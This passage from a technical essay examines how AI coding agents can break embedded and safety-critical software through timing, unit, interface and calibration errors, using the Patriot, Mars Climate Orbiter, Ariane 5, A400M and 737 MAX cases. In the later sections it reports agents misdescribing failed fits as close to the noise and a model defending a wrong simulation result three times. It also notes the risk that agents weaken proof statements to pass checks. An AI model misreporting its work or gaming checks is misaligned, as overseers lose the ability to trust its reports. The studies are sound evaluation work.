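The prediction depends on the difference between two times, so the errors from a slightly slow clock almost cancel if both times are too small by the same proportion. According to *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (Skeel, 1992), they did not cancel because the programmers had inserted a more accurate conversion routine in only some of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. The computer therefore subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the whole error accumulated since start-up in the result. This partial fix did more harm than the original inaccuracy. An agent that corrects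 a calculation in one file but overlooks its counterpart in another would make the same kind of mistake.

Short tests would have shown almost no error. After ten minutes it is about 0.0006 seconds, or roughly a metre of missile flight. The designers had expected the Patriot to be used against aircraft much slower than a Scud, to move often, and to run for only a few hours at a time. At Dhahran it had run for more than 100 hours.

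The Army was warned on 11 February, when it received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The system loses its target at a 50% shift, which by simple proportion happens after about 20 hours. GAO found that Army officials had not used the data to work this out. They released corrected software on 16 February, and five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Earlier delivery might not have saved the barracks, since Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

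### Measured maximum and proven bound

The response-time equation is only as reliable as the execution times that go into it. *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, by Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, reports that the common method of getting these times in most parts of industry is to run the code repeatedly and take the longest result, and explains why this generally gives too low a figure. The slowest run depends on a particular input and processor state, and testers rarely know either.

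Modern processors make execution time harder to predict. They keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, and they start work on instructions before knowing whether the program will need them. The time for one instruction can vary by several orders of magnitude depending on what ran before it. Assuming the worst case for each instruction may not even give the worst case for the whole task. On one Motorola processor, an instruction missing from the cache could make the task finish sooner, because the delay stopped the processor from fetching instructions down the wrong path.

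A proven bound comes from analysis instead of timing runs. A tool examines every path the program could take, combines them with a model of the processor, and calculates a time that no run can exceed. The bound is usually higher than the true worst case because the tool must allow for anything it cannot rule out. The analysis also depends on an accurate processor model and a limit for every loop. If an agent adds a loop that repeats until a sensor responds, no bound exists until someone sets a maximum number of attempts.

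The difference matters when there is little slack. In the original brake controller, suppose the longest measured run of the wheel-speed task is 1 ms but the true worst case is 1.4 ms. With the measured time, the equation gives a response time of 10 ms for the monitor, but the true response time is 16.6 ms, which misses the deadline.

Abtahi and Azim report measured timings for firmware that GPT-4 wrote for sensor and network tasks. They tested the code and returned the faults to the model for repair. Three specialised AI agents helped, one each for security threats, speed and compliance with standards. With all three, "worst-case execution time" fell from 12.8 ms to 8.6 ms, and jitter from 345 to 195 microseconds. With the speed agent alone, they fell slightly further, to 8.4 ms and 182 microseconds.

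Their definition of worst-case execution time is the maximum over *n* runs:

WCET = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

This is the longest time measured in *n* runs, and the next run may take longer. Jitter in the paper is the standard deviation of the same times, which describes typical variation but does not bound it. The times came from the operating system's tick counter, whose ticks are often a millisecond apart, too coarse to measure differences of 195 microseconds in single runs.

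The firmware also ran on QEMU, a program that imitates a processor on an ordinary computer, rather than on a real chip. QEMU does not try to reproduce how long an instruction takes on real hardware, according to its documentation (Bennée, 2020, *TCG Instruction Counting*). Counting instructions does not solve this, and according to the description of a KVM Forum talk (2025), the counts had until then given no meaningful times for processors with several cores. Abtahi and Azim acknowledge that emulation cannot fully capture a device's timing and plan tests on physical boards. Their figures suggest that the repairs made the code faster under emulation, but 8.6 ms is not a suitable value of Cᵢ for a real product.

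### Machine-checked scheduling proofs

The equations themselves can also be wrong. Researchers have traditionally proved them on paper, and some published proofs contained errors. A 2006 paper refuted an accepted timing analysis for the CAN bus, a network that connects controllers in cars. To catch such errors, Prosa, a library of definitions and proofs about scheduling, uses Rocq (formerly Coq), a program that checks every step of a proof. Writing proofs for Rocq is slow, and two 2026 projects used language models to write them.

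Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) built *ProsaBuddy*, a system in which one agent breaks a statement into smaller ones and passes them to other agents to prove. They tested it on 24 statements about scheduling on several processors, which they had translated into Rocq by hand. Using GPT-5.4, ProsaBuddy proved 17, while five rival systems with the same model proved between one and three each. Repeated runs on six statements succeeded 27 times out of 30. The agents could read the original human proofs, but they still proved 15 statements without them. The choice of model mattered more. None of the four other models tested proved more than nine, so newer models may well do better.

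An expert researcher guiding ProsaBuddy took 2 and 3 hours to prove two harder statements that it had failed to prove alone. A second researcher needed 14 and 17 hours to prove them by hand. This is encouraging but anecdotal, since it covers only two statements and two people.

Liu and colleagues require a proof to pass a separate audit as well as compile, because an agent might change the statement, weaken a definition or assume what it had to prove. The audit checks that everything outside the proof is unchanged, apart from imports of trusted libraries, and that the proof contains only permitted commands. The same precaution would suit an agent that can edit both a program and its tests.

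*PROVE-RT* (Shahriyar, Ahmed and Al Arafat, 2026) addresses the earlier step of translating published analyses into Prosa. Its system produced accepted scripts for 134 of 300 items (44.7%), but 278 of the 300 were definitions. The same version completed nine of the 22 lemmas and theorems, which need proofs. Models without the system's guidance did far worse. GPT-5 wrote 148 scripts that compiled and looked plausible, but they were useless for this task because none of them used Prosa.

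An accepted script can still say less than its title suggests. One example in the paper concerns a task that must restart after each fault. The script defines the total time as the normal time W plus an overhead, sets the overhead for *k* faults to *k* × (R + W), where R is the cost of a restart, and then proves that

W + *k* × (R + W) = *k* × (R + W) + W.

The statement is true because the order of addition does not matter. It does not show that a task with *k* restarts finishes within that time. Rocq can check a proof, but as Liu and colleagues point out, no tool can fully check that a formal statement means what its author intended.

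Both systems help researchers prove general results rather than examine an agent's change to firmware. Other tools can then apply those results to particular devices. Liu and colleagues mention one, POET, which calculates response times and produces a certificate that Rocq can check. Model checking of timed systems can also provide a guarantee. A tool like POET could repeat the calculation for the brake controller after every edit, but someone would first have to find out that the wheel-speed task now takes 2 ms.

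## Interfaces: units, signal formats and hardware registers

Code can meet every deadline and still send a number that the next component misinterprets. Components usually exchange bare numbers, and the interface agreement defines what each number means. Much of that agreement may exist only in a datasheet or specification outside the repository, so an agent can break it without editing anything that looks like an interface.

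### What an interface agreement contains

Suppose an electric motor has a temperature sensor that sends its controller one byte at a time, a whole number from 0 to 255. The agreement for this signal might look like this:

| Part | Agreement | Effect of getting it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Degrees Celsius | The controller compares the reading with a limit in Fahrenheit |
| Scale | One degree per count | At half a degree per count, a rise of 60 degrees looks like 30 |
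| Offset | Subtract 40 from the byte | Every reading is 40 degrees out |
| Range | 0 to 250, meaning −40 to 210 °C | A value the agreement excludes enters the calculation |
| Sign | The byte is never negative | The byte 150 becomes −106 |
| Update rate | Every 100 ms | A filter designed for another rate reacts too fast or too slowly |
| Old data | Unknown after 500 ms without a message | The last reading stays in use after a cable breaks |
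| Invalid data | 255 means a sensor fault | A broken sensor looks like a motor at 215 °C |

Values longer than one byte also need an agreed byte order. If the receiver takes the two bytes of the number 400 in the wrong order, it gets 36,865.

A function signature, the line that declares a function's inputs and output, leaves out almost all of this. In C, the signature `int16_t motor_temperature(void)` specifies that the function takes no input and returns a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. The compiler accepts code that treats the result as Celsius, Fahrenheit or a raw byte.

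Two components can use the same data type and still conflict. In *LLM-Based Approach for Enhancing Maintainability of Automotive Architectures*, Petrovic, Mazur and Knoll (2025) constructed a test case in which two pieces of driving software exchange a steering rate. Both use the same 32-bit number format but define the steering direction differently, and this difference appears only in the documentation. If one counts clockwise as positive and the other anticlockwise, a command to steer left turns the wheels right. In another test case, one component sends 50 messages a second and the other expects 100.

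A hardware register is a small storage location in a chip through which software controls the device or reads its state, and each bit can have a separate meaning. For example, the lower bits might set a sensor's sampling rate while the top bit enables an over-temperature alarm. An agent that writes a new sampling rate to the whole register may switch off the alarm. On some chips, reading a status register also clears it, so adding a log statement that prints the status can erase a fault before the safety code reads it. Ordinary memory does not behave this way, so engineers find wrong register bits mainly by driving the device's inputs and watching its response.

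### An offset subtracted twice

In the motor controller, the driver (the code that reads the sensor) already subtracts 40 and returns degrees Celsius. A developer asks an agent to add a cutoff that stops the motor at 105 °C. The agent reads in a signal format document that the temperature is the byte minus 40, and subtracts 40 from the driver's result.

| Real temperature | Byte from the sensor | Driver returns | Cutoff code calculates | Motor stops? |
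|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 60 | 20 | −20 | No |
| 110 °C | 150 | 110 | 70 | No |
| 145 °C | 185 | 145 | 105 | Yes |

The agent then tests the cutoff on a computer that has no sensor, so it replaces the driver with a stand-in that returns a fixed number. The agent assumes the driver returns raw bytes, so it makes the stand-in return 150 for a motor at 110 °C. The new code subtracts 40, gets 110 and stops the motor, and the test passes. If the test had sent the byte 150 through the real driver, the driver would have returned 110, the cutoff code would have calculated 70, and the test would have failed.

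A reviewer who compares the new line with the document will find the same offset there and may approve the change. The document is correct, but it describes the byte rather than the driver's output.

Forgetting the offset would be less dangerous, because the motor would stop at 65 °C and its users would soon complain. The doubled offset causes no visible trouble until the motor overheats.

### Mars Climate Orbiter: the wrong unit in a file

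NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite, on 23 September 1999 as it arrived at Mars. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss to one file passed between two programs on the ground.

The spacecraft regularly fired small thrusters to slow the flywheels that controlled its orientation. After each firing, a program on the ground calculated the impulse (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file. The navigation software used the file to work out how far each firing had pushed the spacecraft off course. The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the program wrote pound-seconds. One pound-second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigators underestimated the effect of every firing by that factor.

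Each error was small, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected, because sunlight pushed unevenly on the spacecraft's one-sided solar panel. The errors added up over nine months. The navigators had aimed for a closest approach of 226 km above Mars. About an hour before the engine burn that should have put the spacecraft into orbit, they calculated that it might be as low as 110 km. Corrected calculations after the loss gave 57 km, below the minimum of 80 km that the spacecraft needed to survive.

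The error was hard to see from Earth because navigators measured the spacecraft's speed from the shift in its radio signal, which reveals only motion towards or away from Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly sideways. Format errors had also kept the file out of use for the first four months. Within a week of its first use in April 1999, the navigators noticed odd data in it, but they pursued the problem by e-mail rather than through the formal reporting system.

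The failed assumption was that the numbers in the file followed the specification. The specification was right, and the software on board did the same calculation in the correct unit. An end-to-end test comparing the ground program's output with the specification should have exposed the error, but NASA's investigators found no sign of such a test. The spacecraft also sent its own calculations of the velocity changes to Earth. The navigators did not know this until long after launch, and the investigators concluded that an early comparison with the tracking data might have revealed the wrong unit. A later case study, NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009), adds that independent reviews should have caught the error before launch.

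### Ariane 5: reused code outside its range

The Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the breakup to software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. One software function aligned the system before launch. On Ariane 4, engineers had kept this function running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that they could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 did not need this, but the project kept the function so that both rockets would use the same software.

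The function calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, whose maximum value is 32,767. The value always fitted on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, so the value grew too large. The conversion failed, and the computer shut itself down as its specification required. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had failed the same way a fraction of a second earlier.

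The failed unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer misinterpreted as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke apart.

Two interface assumptions therefore failed: that the velocity value would stay within the Ariane 4 range, and that whatever the unit sent would be a measurement. The engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion might fail and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the processor's workload, believing that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The code contained no record of this reasoning, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

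Engineers could have exposed the fault on the ground by feeding the unit simulated acceleration signals for an Ariane 5 flight. They ran many simulations of the complete flight, but with software models in place of the two real units. After the accident, simulations that used the unit's software and the actual trajectory reproduced the failure. The Inquiry Board recommended identifying every implicit assumption in the code about values from the equipment, and adding trajectory data to the specifications and test requirements.

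An agent that copies a driver from an earlier product runs the same risk. The driver's old tests will still pass because they contain values from that product.

### Evidence on unit errors

Human programmers often mix up units. *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations* (Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum, 2017) describes a tool that checks the units in robot software. The tool starts from shared libraries whose data fields have known units, such as metres per second for a robot's speed. It follows those units through each calculation and reports additions or comparisons of quantities with mismatched units. It found inconsistencies in 11% of 213 open-source systems totalling more than 900,000 lines of code. Of the inconsistencies it reported with high confidence, 87% were real.

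One such error adds metres to square metres. *Artifact (software + dataset) for "Phys"*, which describes a later tool, gives a version in which a developer wants the straight-line distance to a goal but types a plus sign in place of a multiplication sign:

wrong: √(x² + y + y)  correct: √(x² + y²)

The two formulas agree when y is 2, because 2 + 2 = 2 × 2, so a test with that value would pass. With x = 3 and y = 4, the wrong formula gives 4.1 instead of 5.

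*SA4U*, a 2022 paper on drone firmware, cites findings that unit errors make up over 10% of bugs in such firmware and that over 30% of these errors cause crashes. The paper's tool found 14 previously unknown bugs in ArduPilot and PX4, two widely used open-source systems.

Language models make these errors too. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026) gave agents a competition problem in which a fleet of spacecraft must mine asteroids. They took 20 of the best initial solutions by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, let an agent debug each one up to 20 times, and examined the resulting attempts by hand. No attempt produced a valid solution, and inconsistent units and coordinate systems were the most critical and widespread source of error. The agent often mixed the task's units with the different default units of a software library. When a route calculation failed because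 the code supplied astronomical units (about 150 million km each) instead of kilometres, the agent would misdiagnose the problem, widen the range of launch dates and search again.

Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, tested eight models on writing scripts for LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms. The hardest task was to simulate a metal projectile striking a target at 2 km/s. Models frequently wrote the speed as 2000, as if the program expected metres per second. The chosen settings use ångströms per picosecond, each equal to 100 m/s, so the correct value is 20, and entering 2000 makes the projectile move 100 times too fast. Only one of 80 scripts for this task was fully correct, although scripts also failed for many other reasons.

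Holbrook and colleagues then gave two models a tool that checked a script's syntax and ran its first few steps. Five of six scripts, covering all three tasks in the study, were correct. The sixth passed every automatic check but described a system 3.3 times too large in each direction, because the model had multiplied by the spacing between atoms one time too many. This is the same kind of mistake as subtracting the temperature offset twice. A human expert found it only by examining the physical set-up.

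Neither study involved firmware, and both used models older than the best available in late 2026. A more recent test suggests that current agents can repair many interface faults if they can see the result. In *RoboDx*, Dan (2026) inserted faults into the navigation software of a simulated robot, including wrong coordinate conversions, timestamps, message routes and configuration values. The agents could run the simulator, and Dan then tested their repairs on hidden driving missions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 98 of 100 tasks.

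However, Dan analysed 49 of Opus's successful repairs to software with two faults and found that only 17 had removed both. The remaining faults had no effect in the hidden missions once the other fault was gone. Documentation seemed to help. Opus removed both faults in 14 of the 19 repairs where the documentation stated the correct form for every fault of this kind, compared with 3 of the other 30. The faults in the two groups differed, so the documentation may not explain the whole gap.

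### Types that carry units

A programming language can attach a unit to each number's type, so that the compiler rejects a mismatch before the program runs. *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (Allen, 2026) describes a small language of this kind, in which adding metres to feet is an error until the programmer explicitly converts one of them. Allen also proves that a program does not need to carry the units while it runs, so in principle the checks need not slow it down.

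Conversion factors can still be wrong in a language with unit types. In F#, for example, programmers write the factors themselves, and the compiler checks a factor's units but not its value. Allen cites an equation in a weather model that converted grams to micrograms by multiplying by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶, which made the result a trillion times too small. Allen's own language checks whether the declared factors agree with one another. If a program declares that a yard is 3 feet, a foot is 0.3048 metres and a yard is 0.9 metres, the checker rejects the set, because the first two declarations make a yard 0.9144 metres. It could not detect a wrong factor that didn't conflict with any other.

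Unit types would not necessarily prevent the doubled temperature offset, because both the driver's result and the agent's result are in degrees Celsius. A stricter design gives raw bytes and temperatures separate types and provides one conversion function that accepts only raw bytes. Passing a temperature to that function would cause a compiler error. An agent could still extract the plain number and subtract 40 from it, but a reviewer would be more likely to notice such an odd step.

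The protection also ends when data leave the program. Mars Climate Orbiter's two ground programs exchanged data through a file, where a number keeps its unit only if the format records it and the receiving program checks it. In existing projects, developers must also add units to old code or move it to a new library, which is work that Ore and colleagues designed their tool to avoid.

### Generated interface code and automatic checks

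Teams can also record the agreed format in one machine-readable description and generate the code for both sides from it. For the motor sensor, the description would list the offset, scale, range and fault value, and a generator would produce the code that packs and unpacks the byte. Both sides then use the same format unless one device runs code from an older version. If the description is wrong, both sides will apply the same error. An agent can also reintroduce a mismatch by editing the generated code or adding another conversion after it.

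Automatic checkers work on existing code, but only where they can determine what the numbers mean. Kate, Ore and colleagues (2018) noted that Ore's earlier tool assigned units to only a small fraction of the physical quantities stored outside the shared libraries' own data types. The SA4U tool gets more information from the definitions of the drone's communication protocols and from recorded simulations. Petrovic and colleagues proposed using a language model to compare documentation, models and source code, and tried this with GPT-4o. In their steering example, the checker could succeed only because the documentation described both conventions. Formal proof can show that code satisfies a written interface contract for every input, but someone must first write the missing convention into the contract.

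### Checks while the system runs

A range check rejects values that the agreement rules out. In the motor controller, it would catch the doubled offset only when the motor is colder than 0 °C, because the calculated temperature otherwise stays within the −40 °C limit. A range check on Mars Climate Orbiter's file might also have missed the error, since an impulse 4.45 times too small can still be plausible. But on Ariane 5, checking the value before the conversion could have prevented the error that shut down both units.

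Comparing two independent measurements can expose wrong values that a range check would accept. A motor left unused overnight should be about as warm as the air around it. If the air sensor reads 20 °C and the motor sensor reads −20 °C, the software can prevent startup.

A freshness check detects data that are out of date because new messages have stopped arriving. The sender adds a counter or timestamp to each message, and the receiver rejects a value that is too old. The time limit must match the real update rate. If the limit is set to 10 ms for a rate of 100 messages a second, the receiver will repeatedly reject good data from a sender that transmits 50 a second.

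The software also needs a safe response when a check fails. Stopping may be right for the motor, but it was disastrous for Ariane 5's guidance. The Inquiry Board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimate, and the receiver must be able to distinguish that estimate from a fault code. Each added check takes processor time, so an agent that adds one has to consider whether every task will still meet its deadline.

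## Calibration: numbers that are right for only one system

An interface value is right if both sides follow the same agreement, but a calibration parameter has to suit the individual system. The same number can be right for one engine and dangerous for the next one off the production line. An agent can make the parameter wrong by changing it, or by changing something it depends on without updating it.

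### How engineers set calibration parameters

The simplest parameters come from a bench measurement. A technician puts a known weight on a force sensor, reads the output and stores the factor that converts output to force. Other values depend on how the whole machine behaves, so engineers tune them in vehicle or flight trials. When the right value varies with operating conditions, they fill in a table, which car engineers call a map.

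*Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning* (Kampmeier, Badalian et al., 2026) describes one such map in the control unit of a diesel engine. Its inputs are the engine speed and the fuel injected per stroke, and its output is the mass of air that should enter the cylinder. Too little air produces soot and hotter exhaust, while too much produces nitrogen oxides and strains the turbocharger. Engineers must recalibrate the map whenever the engine's hardware changes.

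Kampmeier and colleagues automated this work with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and reward. They connected a real control unit to a simulated engine and vehicle, started from a poor map and let the program make small corrections. They ran the same seven-minute stretch of a standard driving cycle 2,463 times, which took 295 hours of engine time. The learning computations took another 116 hours, so one map took 411 machine hours, or about 17 days. The resulting map performed about as well as the production map, with less nitrogen oxide and slightly more soot. They give no figure for manual calibration but describe it as far more work.

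The program changed the entries that the test drive used often and left the rest almost as they were. The drive involved mostly low and medium loads, so many entries for heavy loads probably kept their starting values. The finished table does not show which entries were tuned.

Some calibration parameters are constants in the source code. Others are in a separate data file that a technician loads into the control unit with the program, so that one program can run several engine variants. Values for a single device, such as its sensor offset, are often stored in its memory at the factory and never enter the repository.

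In the code, a map is a block of numbers such as 412, 405 and 398, and a single parameter may be a line that sets a name to 0.1. Neither shows what hardware it is for or what test produced it, so habits that improve ordinary software become risky. For example, two sensors may happen to have the same conversion factor. If an agent merges the two constants, recalibrating one sensor will cause an error in the other.

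### A filter that depends on its task period

Suppose a motor controller shuts the motor off when the current exceeds 50 amperes, because a jammed motor draws a heavy current and overheats. Single readings are noisy, so the firmware smooths them with a filter:

y += a(x − y)

Here *x* is the new reading, *y* is the smoothed value and *a* is a calibration parameter. With a = 0.1, each update moves *y* a tenth of the way towards the latest reading. The engineers tuned *a* on the real motor, with a task that runs every 10 ms.

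If the current jumps to a new level and stays there, each update leaves a fraction 1 − a of the remaining gap, so (1 − a)ⁿ of it is left after *n* updates. The time constant τ is the time in which the gap shrinks to 1/e, or about 37%. For a task with period T,

τ = −T / ln(1 − a)

With a = 0.1 and T = 10 ms, this gives about 95 ms.

An agent assigned to save processor time changes the period to 50 ms but does not change *a*, so the time constant becomes about 475 ms. The table shows what happens when the motor jams and its current jumps from 20 to 60 amperes. The last column shows the result if the agent also recalculates *a*.

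| | Original | Period changed | Period and *a* changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 10 ms | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| *a* | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.41 |
| Time constant | 95 ms | 475 ms | 95 ms |
| Updates until *y* exceeds 50 A | 14 | 14 | 3 |
| Longest time to shutoff | 140 ms | 700 ms | 150 ms |

If the motor can withstand this current for only half a second, the shutoff now comes too late. The filter's unit tests still pass because its outputs depend only on the readings and their order, not on the time between them. The result of the deadline calculation even improves, because the task runs a fifth as often.

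The agent can restore the time constant by setting a = 1 − e^(−T/τ), which gives 0.41, but this does not restore the smoothing. If the noise is independent from one reading to the next, the fraction that remains in *y*, measured by standard deviation, is √(a / (2 − a)). That fraction rises from 23% to 51%, so noise alone might now stop a healthy motor. Someone has to test the new pair of values on the real hardware.

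### Missing engine data on the Airbus A400M

On 9 May 2015 an Airbus A400M, a military transport aircraft with four propeller engines, crashed near Seville on a test flight, killing four of its six crew. The Spanish military investigators' report is confidential, but *Airbus knew of software vulnerability before A400M crash* (Hepher, 2017) describes extracts from it.

Each engine's computer needs torque calibration parameters unique to that engine. Without them, it cannot interpret the engine's readings, according to The Irish Times' *Spain plane crash may have been due to missing data*. Before the flight, Airbus workers tried to install engine software, but the first attempt failed and wiped the calibration data for three engines. A later upload installed the software but did not restore the data.

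The cockpit gave no alert on the ground because the first warning was designed to come at 120 metres. After take-off, the power of the three engines froze. The crew moved the power levers to "flight idle" to reduce it, and the engines then stayed at idle despite attempts to regain power, according to an Airbus statement in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Airbus confirms engine failure on military plane crash in Spain* (2015).

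The computers apparently worked as designed. Locking the power can limit the damage when one of four engines has a fault, but here a single installation problem affected three of them.

The engine makers had warned Airbus and the European Aviation Safety Agency in October 2014 that installation errors could erase engine data without any warning before take-off. Their warning concerned human error, and the fault before the crash was technical, but Hepher reports that the investigators still concluded it should have led to a fuller risk analysis of the installation process. Regulators had also reviewed the late cockpit warning in 2014 and accepted it because a failure seemed unlikely and the installation procedure included extra checks.

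### The stabiliser limit on the 737 MAX

The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is software on the Boeing 737 MAX. It pushes the aircraft's nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail, when a sensor indicates that the nose is too high relative to the airflow. False sensor readings activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

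During development, Boeing raised the limit on MCAS movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing chose this limit rather than measuring it from one device, but like a calibration parameter, it was a single number whose justification lay outside the code. *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 Max design certification* (Anchorage Daily News, 2019) quotes the Indonesian investigators' final report on the Lion Air crash, which found that the new limit allowed much more movement than the original safety assessment specified.

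Boeing raised the limit in 2016, while the aircraft was in flight tests, and flight-test staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, knew about the change. But a US government inspector found that Boeing had submitted no certification documents on it, and key FAA certification engineers said they had not known of it (AIN's *IG report says Boeing withheld Max data FAA*, 2020). The FAA had not examined the original version of MCAS in detail either, because Boeing had indicated that the system would rarely activate (Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds*, 2020).

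Boeing's hazard analysis rated an unintended MCAS movement as "major", a milder category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". According to the Indonesian report, quoted by AirInsight, that rating did not require a more rigorous analysis of the failure. AirlineRatings reports that Boeing therefore did not test the full 2.5 degrees in a flight simulator or examine repeated false activations like those that pushed the nose down on the Lion Air flight.

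The false readings on that flight came from a miscalibrated sensor. An earlier repair had left the replacement sensor 21 degrees out of alignment, and nobody noticed when it was installed, according to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*. The software was then using both a bad measurement and an unsafe limit.

If an agent made the same change today, a reviewer might see a one-line change from 0.6 to 2.5. The new value would work as intended in any test with a healthy sensor, and only the safety assessment would show why the old value mattered.

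### Agents that fit models to measurements

Agents can also do the calibration themselves. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (October 2026), Frochte and Schmidt tested how well agents calibrate models and whether they recognise a bad result. The agents had to build models in Modelica, a language that describes a physical system as connected components such as springs, resistors and motors.

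Each agent received a description of a device, recorded measurements and, for the simulated devices, the noise level of each sensor. It chose the components, wrote a program to fit their parameters to the measurements, and reported the remaining errors. Four of the five devices were simulated: a mass on a spring, a sled with friction, an electric motor with a flywheel, and a battery-driven drive train. The fifth was a real switching magnet. The experiment tested sixteen AI models, and each run allowed one attempt without feedback.

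For the simulated devices, Frochte and Schmidt divided the model's typical error (the root mean square error, RMSE) by the sensor noise σ. A model passed if

RMSE / σ ≤ √2

on every experiment, both those used for fitting and one kept aside for validation. Even a perfect model scores about 1, because the noise remains. A model with a systematic error *b* has an expected squared error of σ² + b², so a score of √2 means that the systematic error is as large as the noise. The agents knew σ but not the threshold.

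Seven of the sixteen models never reached the threshold and dropped out after three tasks. The other nine produced 138 graded runs on the simulated devices:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Solved | 85 |
| Missed the threshold on the agent's own fitting data | 40 |
| Missed it only on the validation data | 6 |
| Delivered a file with starting guesses instead of fitted values | 2 |
| Delivered no gradable model | 5 |

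The solve rate is 62%, and it would be lower if the seven weaker models were included. Claude Opus 5 and gpt-5.6-sol solved all four tasks in every run.

The 40 runs that missed the threshold on their own fitting data are the most worrying, because the agents had all the numbers they needed to notice the failure. Their median error was 3.6 times the noise. All 40 came from AI models that had solved another task. In 23 of the runs, the agent mentioned the excess error or a weakness in the fitted model in its report but delivered the model anyway. In another 11, the agent described the fit as close to the noise, although the error it reported was above the threshold. One of these agents reported an error of 0.858 amperes against a noise of 0.5, a ratio of 1.72, and described its errors as "at or just above the noise floor".

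Many of these errors arose because the recordings gave the input force only at intervals and 16 of the runs joined the points with straight lines. This turned each sudden step into a ramp and delayed it, and the fitting program compensated by shifting the physical parameters. On the spring task, eight runs by three AI models arrived at nearly the same mass, about 1% too low, and their errors on the validation data were about 12 times the noise. An engineer who saw eight separate fits agree might reasonably have trusted them.

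Agents did better when the instructions stated the threshold. Frochte and Schmidt added it and reran three combinations of model and task that had often failed. The agents solved the task in 13 of 24 runs, compared with none of nine under the original instructions. In all but one of the new runs, the agent compared its errors with the threshold. The remaining run ended without a report. The gain may be smaller elsewhere, because the researchers chose these combinations for their room for improvement.

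But a model can pass and still be physically impossible. One drive-train model had errors of only 1.03 times the noise, yet its motor turned 32.9 kilojoules of electrical energy into 62.1 kilojoules of mechanical energy. The same motor constant should appear in two of the model's equations, but the agent had fitted it separately in each and obtained 0.614 and 1.158. The battery voltage, resistance and inductance had all come out too low by matching factors, so the predicted current and speed still agreed with the measurements. More measurements of the same kind could not have exposed the error, but comparing the motor's input and output power did so immediately.

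In one of the two runs that delivered starting guesses, the agent's report listed values within 0.1% of the correct ones, but the delivered file contained the guesses and produced errors 750 times the noise. As on the A400M, the correct numbers had existed but were missing from the place where the software would use them.

These were simulation models, not firmware, and Frochte and Schmidt say that their criteria are not a safety certification. The magnet example also shows why a model that fits one device well may not fit new hardware. Two models of the magnet behaved almost identically, but its builder judged that he could adapt only one to a new geometry. The other used fitted lengths and areas that matched no real dimension, so he would have to calibrate it again.

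### A wrong value that survived thirteen prompts

A wrong number can also persist because every later step takes it as given. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) follows a researcher who used AI agents to simulate a furnace in which gas flows through a tube and deposits graphene on copper. The researcher had no experience with such simulations and built the model in six stages, with a check after each.

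In the third stage, GPT set the speed of the gas at the inlet to 14.6 metres per second instead of the correct 3.45. The check required the speed at the centre of the tube to be twice the inlet speed, which is true of this kind of flow at any inlet speed. The wrong value therefore passed and went unnoticed for thirteen prompts, until the sixth stage.

The correct speed can be calculated from the flow rate, pressure, temperature and width of the tube. The gas enters at 300 kelvin and the furnace is at 1,273. Multiplying 3.45 by 1,273/300 gives 14.6, so the agent may have used the furnace temperature for the inlet. A short independent calculation would have caught the error, and Chiang and He recommend one for every numerical parameter.

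Asking the agent to check itself was less reliable. In a later stage, a Claude model produced a simulation in which graphene covered the copper about 200 times too fast. When the researcher questioned the result, the agent defended it three times, using increasingly elaborate physical arguments that were plausible enough to mislead a newcomer. This was one case study, with models from the first half of 2026.

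### Keeping a number tied to its system

The first defence is to give each parameter an owner, a person or team that must approve any change to it. A project can keep calibration data in a separate directory and block changes that lack the owner's approval. Ownership should also cover installation. Hepher reports that Airbus and the A400M's engine makers disagreed about whose staff should have loaded the engine software.

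Ownership of *a* would not have stopped the filter edit, because the agent changed only the period. For that, the project needs a record of where the number came from and what it depends on. An entry for the motor's current filter might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value | a = 0.1 |
| Purpose | Smooth the current for the jam shutoff |
| Origin | Bench test of this motor and current sensor |
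| Requirement | Shut off within 150 ms of a jump from 20 to 60 A |
| Valid for | Task period of 10 ms |
| Allowed range | 0.09 to 0.2 |
| Recalibrate after | A change of motor, sensor, period or current limit |
| Owner | Motor protection team |

The agent can read this entry before it edits the period. A build script can also compare the recorded period with the one in the code and stop if they differ. This check works even if the agent never opens the record.

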